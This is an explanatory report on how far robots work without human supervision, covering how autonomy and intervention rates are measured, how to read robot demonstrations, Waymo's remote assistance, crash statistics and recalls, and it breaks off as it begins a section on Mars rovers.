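# How far robots can work without human supervision, and what limits them

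## What "without supervision" means and how it is measured

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses its next action and carries it out without a person steering it. Such robots now carry passengers, drive across Mars, pick goods in warehouses and fold towels. Some work for hours or days with nobody watching. Others look just as capable on video but still need a person at the controls, at a screen or in the next room. The amount of human attention a robot needs largely determines what it costs to run and where it can work, but calling a robot "autonomous" tells readers very little about how much it needs.

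*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reserves the word "autonomous" for robots that perceive, decide and act without human control. This excludes the large majority of industrial robots now at work, including some that run unwatched. Car factories, for example, have for decades used welding arms that repeat one programmed path thousands of times with nobody near them. A purely scripted arm does not detect where the frame is, so it welds the wrong spot if the frame arrives a hand's breadth to the left. It needs no supervision because engineers removed the variation from its surroundings beforehand.

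### What people still do

People can control a working robot, watch it, answer its calls, or only maintain it.

Controlling, or teleoperation, means that a distant person directly moves the robot's arms or wheels. Hidden operators were apparently controlling Tesla's Optimus humanoids this way when the robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). Teleoperation can make sense in dangerous or distant places, but it saves no labour.

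Under continuous watching, the robot controls its own movements while a person follows all of them, ready to step in. This takes the person's full attention even during an hour when they never intervene. When someone steps in also depends on who is watching. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices waited for obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped. One participant with moderate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds before helping a robot stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. The number of interventions therefore depends partly on the person watching.

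A person who only answers a robot's calls for help can do something else until the robot needs them. The robot has to detect that it cannot continue, reach a safe stop (a state it can enter by itself in which the remaining risk is acceptable) and request help. The person may then take over the controls, or may only answer a question while the robot keeps control of its movements. Remote assistance for Waymo's driverless taxis works in the second way.

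Maintenance covers charging, cleaning, repairs and the like. It is what remains when a robot needs nobody for the task itself.

For practical purposes, a robot works without supervision when nobody controls or watches it. People may still respond when it calls for help, but the more often it calls, the less labour it saves. Accounts of how much help a robot needs tend to omit the work of putting objects back so that it can start again. *Robots That Last* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes logging human minutes separately for correction, rescue, reset and teaching. That seems right, since a robot may need little help of one kind and a lot of another.

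### Where a robot's abilities come from

Any claim that a robot is autonomous applies only within its operating domain, the stated set of places, objects, conditions and tasks for which its maker intends it. For example, the domain might be "these forty streets, in daylight, without snow" or "sealed cardboard boxes under 20 kilograms from this conveyor". Narrowing the domain is often the easiest way to raise a reliability figure, so figures from different domains are not really comparable.

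Inside the domain, a program called a policy, now usually a trained neural network, turns what the robot senses into what it does next. The most common way to train a policy for work with the hands is from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's maker explains that someone teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. The trained model works well in situations the recordings cover. Kolhar (2026), who tests humanoids at the company Figure AI, writes in *We know how to build smarter robots* that outside those situations it can fail over something as small as a different floor texture or an object at an unfamiliar angle.

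Pretraining is meant to lessen this. Engineers first train a model on large and varied data that has little to do with the final job, then fine-tune it by training it further on data from one task, site or robot. Vision-language-action models, for example, start from a model pretrained on images and text. In *Habilis-β* (2026), Tommoro Robotics built on such a model and added a second round of pretraining on "play", recordings of people controlling the robot to handle objects with no set task. It then fine-tuned the result on about 10 hours of demonstrations of the target workflow. Rivière and Denain found that pretraining has become the default for robots that handle objects, but the best results on hard tasks still come after fine-tuning on those tasks.

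### Three measures that come apart

The success rate is the percentage of attempts that meet a stated standard. The intervention rate is the number of human actions the robot needed per hour, mile or task. The autonomy share is the percentage of working time when no person controls or corrects the robot. People often quote one of these measures as if it implied the others.

A robot's success rate doesn't show how much supervision it needs. A robot that drops one parcel in fifty and carries on has a 98% success rate with no interventions, while one that a person rescues just before each drop may score 100% and need help all day. Retries also make success rates harder to interpret. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that 90% success with retries is not the same as 90% on the first attempt, and they ask for assisted successes to be reported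 separately.

The autonomy share overstates the independence of robots that need help often but briefly. If a person corrects a robot for 15 seconds in every three minutes, its autonomy share is about 92%, but the person can never leave. A robot that works alone for eleven hours and then needs an hour of teleoperation has the same share, and its helper can spend most of the day elsewhere. The share also depends on whether it is measured by time or distance. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), walking robots that surveyed woodland moved on their own for more than 90% of the mission time but only 80% of the distance. Most interventions lasted under 20 seconds.

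The names of these measures are also used inconsistently. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines "intervention rate" as the fraction of time steps in which an intervention is active. That is close to 100% minus the autonomy share, and does not count the number of interventions.

In Tommoro's own tests, two measures moved in opposite directions. The company ran its policy in simulation for an hour at a time and counted an intervention whenever the robot missed a time limit. One version had learned from demonstrations in which the slow, easy movements were compressed.

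| Version in simulation | Tasks completed per hour | Success rate | Mean time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 250.5 | 76.8% | 72.4 seconds |
| Compressed movements | 572.6 | 78.5% | 39.2 seconds |

The faster version succeeds slightly more often, but it needs help almost twice as often because it makes more attempts per hour. Per completed task, it needs somewhat less help. Dividing the published averages gives roughly 16 interventions per 100 tasks for the faster version and 20 for the slower one, though this is crude because the averages pool three tasks of different speeds. A warehouse manager who pays by the parcel would choose the faster version, but one with a single technician for the whole floor might not.

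### From percentages to hours

Success rates near 100% look alike, but converting them into time between failures shows how much they differ. For example, a robot might handle 100 items an hour and need a person's help after every failure.

| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 items | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 1 hour |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 100 hours |

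A robot that is 99% reliable needs somebody nearby. At 99.9%, it gets through an eight-hour shift without a failure a little less than half the time. Each additional nine cuts the human labour needed by a factor of ten, so imprecise statements about reliability are especially unhelpful when reliability is high. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put warehouse picking at over 99%, "possibly 99.9%", but the lower figure would require ten times as much staffing as the higher one.

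Long tasks fail more often because the success rates of the steps multiply. If a task has 20 steps and the robot has a 99% chance of completing each, its chance of completing the whole task is 0.99^20, or about 82%. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% on every step. Each rate in this calculation is the chance of completing a step given that the robot has reached it, as Gao and colleagues specify, and a poorly executed early step can lower the chance of completing a later one.

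The multiplication assumes that a failed step ends the task, but a good robot can recover from some failures. If the robot notices each failed step and tries it once more, with the same 99% chance of success, a step fails for good only once in 10,000 times, and the 20-step task succeeds about 99.8% of the time. Recovery can therefore improve reliability more than a better first attempt. But the robot has to notice the failure, and the step must still be possible, as it may be after the robot drops a cup but not if the cup breaks.

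### How many robots one person can serve

If each robot calls a person for help once per hour of work and each call takes three minutes, one robot takes up 3/60, or 5%, of that person's time. One person can therefore keep at most 20 robots working. In general, the maximum number of robots per person is 60 divided by the product of calls per robot-hour and minutes per call, so halving either one doubles the maximum.

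The real number is lower because calls coincide. The simplest queueing model assumes that calls arrive at random and that help takes three minutes on average but varies. With 10 robots, a robot waits about two minutes before the person gets to it. With 20, it waits about eight minutes, and about three of the 20 are standing still at any moment. An eight-minute wait is tolerable in a laundry but not when a vehicle is blocking a junction. The model also underestimates waits because real calls cluster. A network fault or a sudden snowfall, for example, can stop a whole fleet at once.

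Current learned policies often need too much human help by this measure. In a one-hour test on a real humanoid that packed goods from two bins into boxes on a conveyor, Tommoro reported 82.7% success and 137 seconds between interventions, or about 26 interventions an hour. If each took three minutes, the robot would need 78 minutes of help for every hour of work, which is more than one full-time person, though resets in a test may well be quicker. The robot did far better than the rival policies the company tried, so it is not a weak example.

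Intervention rates can fall as a robot learns from the help it gets. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system in which several robots share human helpers. Over two rounds of fine-tuning, the system's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method called Sirius. *ARMADA* infers that the same human effort could cover more robots. The ceiling formula supports this inference, provided that the remaining calls for help are not the long and difficult ones.

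### What a run without failures proves

A robot completes 50 attempts and fails none. It is tempting to conclude that it practically never fails, but 50 attempts cannot show that.

Let p be the true probability of failure on each attempt. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians customarily set this chance to 5% and solve for p, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n when n is reasonably large. The result is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, since any higher rate would produce n straight successes less than one time in twenty. Gao and colleagues give exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 such trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

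The same reasoning applies to operating time. If interventions occur at random at a constant rate, a run of T hours without one gives an upper bound of 3/T interventions per hour. A 24-hour run without interventions is therefore compatible with an average of one every eight hours. Comparing two robots is even harder. By the survey's calculation, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per robot.

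All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and that conditions stay the same. Fifty attempts by one robot on one afternoon, under the same lamps, provide less information than fifty spread over sites and seasons, and more attempts do not make up for conditions that the test left out. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) adds that when a person steps in, nobody learns what the robot would have done. If 1,000 attempts include 2 known failures and 30 that an operator cut short, the robot's failure rate on its own could be anywhere between 0.2% and 3.2%. Calling the 30 interventions precautionary does not narrow the range. The supervised system may therefore be very safe even if the robot's policy is not safe on its own.

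### How to read a demonstration

The public sees robots mostly in videos from their makers, and research papers are not always more informative. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), from Cornell University and the Toyota Research Institute, says that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the criteria for success. Before drawing any conclusion from a video, it helps to check the following.

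- Cuts. The clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts, as Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns. A long uncut take rules this out for the period it covers.
- Speed. Rivière and Denain found demonstrations of bedroom tidying that ran at up to ten times real speed.
- Resets. Someone may rearrange the objects between attempts, on or off camera.
- The choice of objects. Ten shirts of one size and fabric are an easier test than a real laundry basket.
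- Training in the test location. In one film of a robot unlocking a door, the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, and Rivière and Denain suspect that it had trained on that very lock. Small changes can matter enormously here. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated benchmark on which moving the camera cut one policy's success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%.
- Who is in control. The website Token Runner, in *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), looked at ten makers' videos in October 2026 and found a clear statement that the robot was autonomous in three, all from Figure AI. Five carried no statement either way. It is a small, informal count.

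Long livestreams address some of these worries. In May 2026 Figure AI livestreamed three humanoids sorting small packages for more than 24 hours. Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop in package test* reports the company's claims of over 28,000 packages, near-human speed and no remote steering. The bound above would put the failure rate below about 0.01% if no package had gone wrong, but the claims do not establish that. The robots could reset themselves when stuck, a faulty robot could leave for maintenance while another took its place, and the article does not define a failed package. The run is decent evidence of endurance on one narrow task. For a run of this kind He and colleagues would also want the log of human rescues, the causes of downtime, the recurring failures and the value of the service.

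A test by the Chinese maker AGIBOT is in some ways more instructive because it partly failed in public. Six humanoids worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store and completed 1,730 tasks, of which 683 were greetings to customers, according to NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026). The robot stocking shelves could not keep up with turnover. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin on its route, left the shop and did not find its way back. The task total doesn't reflect these failures, and the published tally doesn't include a count of human interventions.

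### A first map of what works

In their 10 February 2026 assessment, Rivière and Denain sorted 14 tasks into five categories, judging each task by the robot that did it best.

| Category | Tasks | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Early research: only fragments shown | 2 | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | 5 | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects precisely; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
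| Validated in the lab | 3 | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | 2 | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | 2 | Picking and placing varied items; manoeuvring underwater |

All three navigation tasks have reached real use, but of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking has. Rivière and Denain argue that this is because autonomy works where the surroundings are controlled or forgiving. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Underwater vehicles' tasks are similarly forgiving, and warehouses can arrange their shelves to suit the robot.

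The map is useful, but some of its evidence is weak. It rests partly on company claims and interviews, and its reliability figure for underwater vehicles, "well above 99%", was inferred from years of commercial use because no official figures were found. It also goes out of date quickly. It places package sorting at the lab stage based on a one-hour film in which Figure's humanoid worked about four times slower than a person, but by May the company was claiming close to human speed for a whole day.

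The categories also do not measure supervision. Both warehouse robots behind the "production" rating for picking still need people. Amazon's Vulcan arm calls for help with items it cannot handle, and an employee has to bring Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes, to the right spot before it can start. Driverless taxis are not among the 14 tasks, although Rivière and Denain call them the "poster child" of autonomous navigation.

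## Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week in more than ten American cities. Nobody watches each car as it drives, so the cars count as unsupervised in the sense used above. In the twelve months to November 2026, the company issued at least five safety recalls, and California barred its driverless cars from freeways.

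### How the car drives

The car senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Its software combines these readings with a detailed stored map that shows the positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so it has to work out only what moves or has changed. It then predicts what each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian will probably do over the next few seconds, plans a path and speed that fit those predictions, and repeats the cycle many times a second. Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, gives the example of a left turn, in which the software identifies the traffic signal, tracks oncoming vehicles, looks for pedestrians in the crosswalk and turns when conditions permit.

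Much of the difficulty is in predicting what other road users will do. A van with its hazard lights on may be parked or about to pull out, and a driverless taxi needs a different plan for each case. One of the failures described below began when Waymo changed its prediction method and its cars started to misjudge school buses.

The operating domain is a set of mapped streets with limits on weather and road type. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve it. A map that Waymo supplied for the state's utilities commission shows the enlarged Northern California zone that the DMV approved on 21 November 2025. DMV rules also let the agency restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and the weather it can operate in. Waymo can shrink the domain on its own within a day by changing the cars' maps or keeping the cars off the road in a storm. It has done so after several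 failures because this is much faster than repairing the software.

When the software finds no safe way forward, the car slows down, moves to the side of the lane if it can, and waits. Whether this is safe depends on the place, because a stationary taxi that is only a nuisance on a quiet street is a danger on a freeway. Other companies plan for calls for help that nobody answers. According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), Aurora's driverless trucks must stay safe even then, for example by pulling off the freeway.

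### How a request for help works

Suppose a taxi reaches roadworks where someone has knocked over half the cones, and it is unclear which lane is closed. The car's software sends a question to a remote assistance agent. Until an answer arrives, the car keeps making its own decisions, and often the scene changes or the software resolves the question before the agent answers.

According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent can view live pictures from the exterior cameras and a 3D rendering of what the car has detected, and can rewind to see how the situation arose. The agent can answer the car's question, for instance by confirming that the cones close the right lane. They can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path.

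The car's software treats the agent's replies as advice. If the agent replies that the left lane is open, the software checks this against what the car's sensors detect there. If they disagree, the car can send another request or stay where it is. If it remains stuck, a roadside crew comes and drives it away.

A driverless taxi can reject a remote agent's advice, which protects passengers if the agent would send the car into an obstacle. This probably protects them less well if the agent misreads a rule. When the car requests help because its software cannot tell which lane is closed, the software has little to check the answer against, and the sensors may detect nothing blocking the closed lane.

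About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Members of Congress objected to the Philippine centres on safety and national security grounds, and one of their concerns was the communication delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 mph covers a little over three metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal if someone in Manila were steering it. The delay matters much less when an agent is answering a question about traffic cones, because the answer takes seconds anyway and the car is usually slow or stationary.

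Only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team may do more than advise. Its members handle collisions, talk to police and arrange towing. They can also prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane. As of February 2026, they had never moved a car this way outside training, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Ed Markey, summarised in Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo also told Markey that it had never used remote driving on the road.

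### How many cars per person

In February 2026 Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week, with about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time. That is about 43 cars in the fleet and 57,000 miles a week for each agent on duty.

These ratios are impressive, but they slightly understate how many workers the company needs per car. Keeping 70 agents on duty at any time means staffing 70 seats for all 168 hours of the week. At 40 hours per employee, that takes about 290 people before allowing for holidays and sick leave, or roughly one employed agent for every ten cars. At any moment, some of the 3,000 cars are also charging, being cleaned or waiting for passengers. The count also omits cleaners, mechanics, roadside crews and the people who answer passengers' questions.

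The ratios give only an upper limit on the intervention rate, because nobody outside the company knows how much of their time the agents spend answering cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride. If they were busy every minute and each request took 30 seconds, the average ride could involve three or four requests. If each request took three minutes, only about six rides in ten could involve one. The true rate might be far below either figure, since some agents must be idle for cars to get quick answers.

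Senator Markey asked seven companies how many assistance sessions they had per mile or per trip, and how often a session changed what the car did. Aurora answered that the frequency "varies". The shuttle company May Mobility, in a reply published with Aurora's, called the numbers confidential and possibly misleading. Waymo's reply, as Interaksyon reports it, was that advice arrives within seconds on average and that the car resolves most requests by itself, but neither statement gives the rate Markey asked for. Markey's office (2026) complained of "a stunning lack of transparency", which seems fair here, since companies could report requests per thousand miles without revealing anything about how their software works.

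The robotaxi company Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by March 2026, after engineers had improved lane changes and other ways of getting around an obstacle. This suggests that software can take over whole categories of request, though the smaller share for one category does not prove that the total number of interactions fell.

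Tesla has relied on closer supervision. In early 2026 most of its robotaxis in Austin still had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, and Miller noted that remote staff also monitored the fleet and stepped in when cars got stuck. Tesla told Markey that these staff occasionally drove a car themselves, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort. Waymo says it does not use such teleoperation. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Tesla has since launched its Cybercab in Austin and that federal regulators opened an investigation one day later. The Cybercab is a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals, so a monitor inside could not steer it and most supervision would have to be remote. It is unclear how many of Tesla's cars now run without either an onboard or a remote monitor.

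### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo's own latest comparison with human drivers, released on 24 September 2026, covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. They had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

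An earlier edition of Waymo's comparison covers 170.7 million miles to December 2025 in four of those cities and includes the rates used to calculate the percentages.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.90 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.28 | 1.63 | −83% |
| Airbag opened in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.12 | −96% |
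| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | −92% |

The safety gains vary widely by type of crash. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 262 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 10. For front-to-rear crashes, where one vehicle hits another from behind, the figures were 102 and 57. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and they are the type that careful driving does least to prevent when the Waymo car is the one in front.

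The benchmark for human drivers comes from police crash reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. The company's researchers included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the taxis used, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because federal regulators estimate that 32% of such crashes are not reported to the police.

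Waymo reports 95% confidence intervals for its results, and a rough calculation from the crash counts gives their approximate width. Waymo's cars had 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts about 38, a 92% reduction. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 77% to 98%. For injury crashes, there were about 122 against about 666 predicted, which narrows the interval to about 78% to 85%. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for either reduction, and the remaining doubts are about whether the comparison is fair.

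Waymo did the study itself, which is an obvious concern. The company replies that it takes its crash data from reports it must by law file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, and that anyone can download the list and repeat the analysis. David Zuby, research chief of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has praised this openness, but his praise does not verify the result. The Los Angeles Times examined part of the federal data and found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

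The correction for unreported crashes raises the human rate by nearly half, which is another objection to the comparison. Without the correction, the human benchmark falls to about 2.65 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is still about 73% lower. Waymo does not apply the correction to crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, and for these the comparison probably slightly favours human drivers.

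The overall reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounted for 31% of the miles but about 60% of the crashes that human drivers would have had. The human benchmark there is 7.47 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.98 in Phoenix. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco, 71% in Phoenix and 64% in Los Angeles. All three are large, but the lower two are probably a better guide to what to expect in a new, more spread-out city.

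Weather is harder to account for. Waymo argues that drawing both sets of data from the same places covers many differences in conditions. It does for hills and heavy traffic, but not for a storm that keeps the taxis parked while people continue to drive. The human benchmark also averages over all drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces ordinary traffic, but it does not show that the car drives better than a sober, attentive taxi driver in a new vehicle.

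The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo excludes them because police data omit vehicles that weren't touched, so counting these crashes would be unfair to Waymo. As a result, if a Waymo stopped in an awkward place and caused two other cars to collide, the crash would not appear in the table.

Even if all these objections have some force, they are unlikely to eliminate a gap of 70% or more. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on city streets, within the domain Waymo has chosen.

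### What the mileage says about deaths

Deaths are too rare to give the same confidence. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they kill fewer people than human drivers. The American rate was then 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound from the previous section, a fleet would have to drive about 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower.

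Waymo had driven just over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026 and at its usual pace would have passed 275 million in July. That distance is enough only if there were no deaths, and the company's comparison puts deaths and serious injuries into one category. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. The national death rate counts every death, so a consistent comparison would also have to include deaths in crashes where a speeding driver hits a stationary Waymo.

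Estimating the actual death rate takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate within 20% of the true rate would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which there would be about 96 deaths at the rate for human drivers. At four million miles a week, Waymo would need about 42 years to drive that far.

The national rate is also a poor comparison for a city taxi because it includes rural roads and freeways. Pooling miles assumes that the cars stay the same, but Waymo keeps changing the software. A new release may be safer than the average of the old ones, or it may have a new fault.

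The serious-injury figures are better evidence about deaths than the death count is. Most fatal crashes differ from serious-injury crashes mainly by chance, so a fleet with 92% fewer serious-injury crashes very likely has fewer fatal ones. That inference would fail if the cars' rare mistakes were unusually deadly, as driving at freeway speed into an area where people are working on foot might be.

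### Five recalls in a year

A recall of driverless software rarely requires a garage visit. Waymo, which owns all its vehicles, sends them new software or new operating limits and files a report with NHTSA.

| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on before a stopped school bus had withdrawn its signals | 3,067 | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
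| May 2026 | Slowed down but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | New software, 16–29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 4,488 | Still in development; no freeway rides meanwhile |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for an officer's hand signal | 4,488 | New software, complete by 6 November 2026 |

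American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on to clear the road. Engineers found the cause in October and released a fix in November. By then, police had issued 12 citations for this behaviour, and there had been no collisions.

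In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, which led to separate federal investigations. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the school-bus violations under review happened after Waymo declared the fix complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The company said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a police officer, so there could have been violations that drew none.

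In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused robotaxis to shut down. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions both this and traffic disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Events like these are difficult for remote assistance because hundreds of cars may need answers from a few dozen agents within minutes.

Waymo's cars next had trouble with flooded roads. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep but drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day the company began to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. This did not fully solve the problem, and about a month later Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas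 because of extreme weather and because its cars were driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported.

Freeways have caused the most persistent trouble. Waymo opened them to passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that on 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving there until it had improved how the cars received information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. In some cases the software had not recognised the construction zone, and in others it had given more weight to avoiding another freeway hazard.

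Elliot Slade, a passenger on one such ride in May, described it in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said he saw construction signs, lights and police, and the car sped up. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood, and Waymo offered him three free rides.

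Waymo took its cars off freeways on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. Its new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also gave remote agents more ways to help a car that had already entered a zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes three cars entering construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions, but the DMV treats this as a single incident on 5 November, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. On 6 November another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in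 San Francisco. The recall documents filed with NHTSA list more events than the DMV named, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, for both testing and passenger rides, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The company stopped freeway rides in its other cities the same day. It said that the encounters on US Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and that it would keep testing on freeways with specialists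 behind the wheel.

The two recalls followed on 19 November, and each covers the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. The hand-signal recall stems from a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. The car had stopped on an officer's signal, but it started moving again after something briefly blocked the officer from view. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the hand-signal fix on 6 November. At the end of November, its only remedy for the closed-lane problem was to keep the cars off freeways.

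### Why few crashes and repeated violations fit together

The same cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and keep driving into roadworks. Both can be true, and the low crash rate is not a reason to dismiss the violations.

The recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents in about 40 days. At February's mileage, the fleet drives about 23 million miles in that time, so this is about one incident per two million miles. Over those 23 million miles, at the rates in the table above, human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes and Waymo about 16. None of the 11 incidents involved a collision, so they don't change either crash figure. The percentage of closed lanes that the cars handled correctly would be a more relevant measure, but Waymo has not published how many they encountered. Eleven failures would be a fairly good record if the cars encountered thousands of closed lanes,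 but a terrible one if they encountered fifty.

Avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules are also partly separate abilities. A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus can still detect a child in front of it and brake, as the company pointed out in its December recall report. Most violations therefore cause no harm, as do most by human drivers. But the school bus rule exists because a child may step out too late for any driver to stop, and good sensors do not shorten a car's braking distance.

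Human mistakes are also mostly independent of one another, while every car in a fleet runs similar software. A confusing row of cones may mislead one human driver in a thousand, but if it misleads the software, it can mislead every Waymo that passes. This is why incidents come in groups, such as five cars on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November. A fleet can have an excellent average and still make the same dangerous mistake several times in one night. One good repair corrects every car at once, although the record on school buses and freeways shows that the first repair is not always good enough.

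Remote assistance does little to prevent such failures, because a car requests help only when its software registers a difficulty. The cars that drove past the ramp signs in Phoenix had not recognised them, so nothing triggered a request. In the school-bus and flood cases, the software detected the hazard but responded wrongly. A person watching each car continuously might have caught these errors, but employing one for every car would cancel the fleet's labour savings.

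The crash statistics do not cover freeways because Waymo's benchmark leaves them out, and even its newest figures end in June, before the autumn incidents. Waymo has shown that its cars are safer than average drivers on city streets, but not yet on freeways. California's decision to ban the cars from freeways and leave them on city streets is consistent with this evidence.

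## Planetary rovers that drive between messages from Earth

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, according to NASA, and a radio signal takes twelve and a half minutes to cover that distance. An engineer steering a rover from Earth would see each rock that many minutes late, and the command to turn would take just as long to arrive. In those 25 minutes, a rover at its full speed of about 4 centimetres per second would travel 63 metres. Perseverance, the six-wheeled rover that NASA landed on Mars in February 2021, therefore drives with nobody steering it or watching it live. People help it before and after each drive, because it cannot get an answer from them within seconds, as a driverless taxi can.

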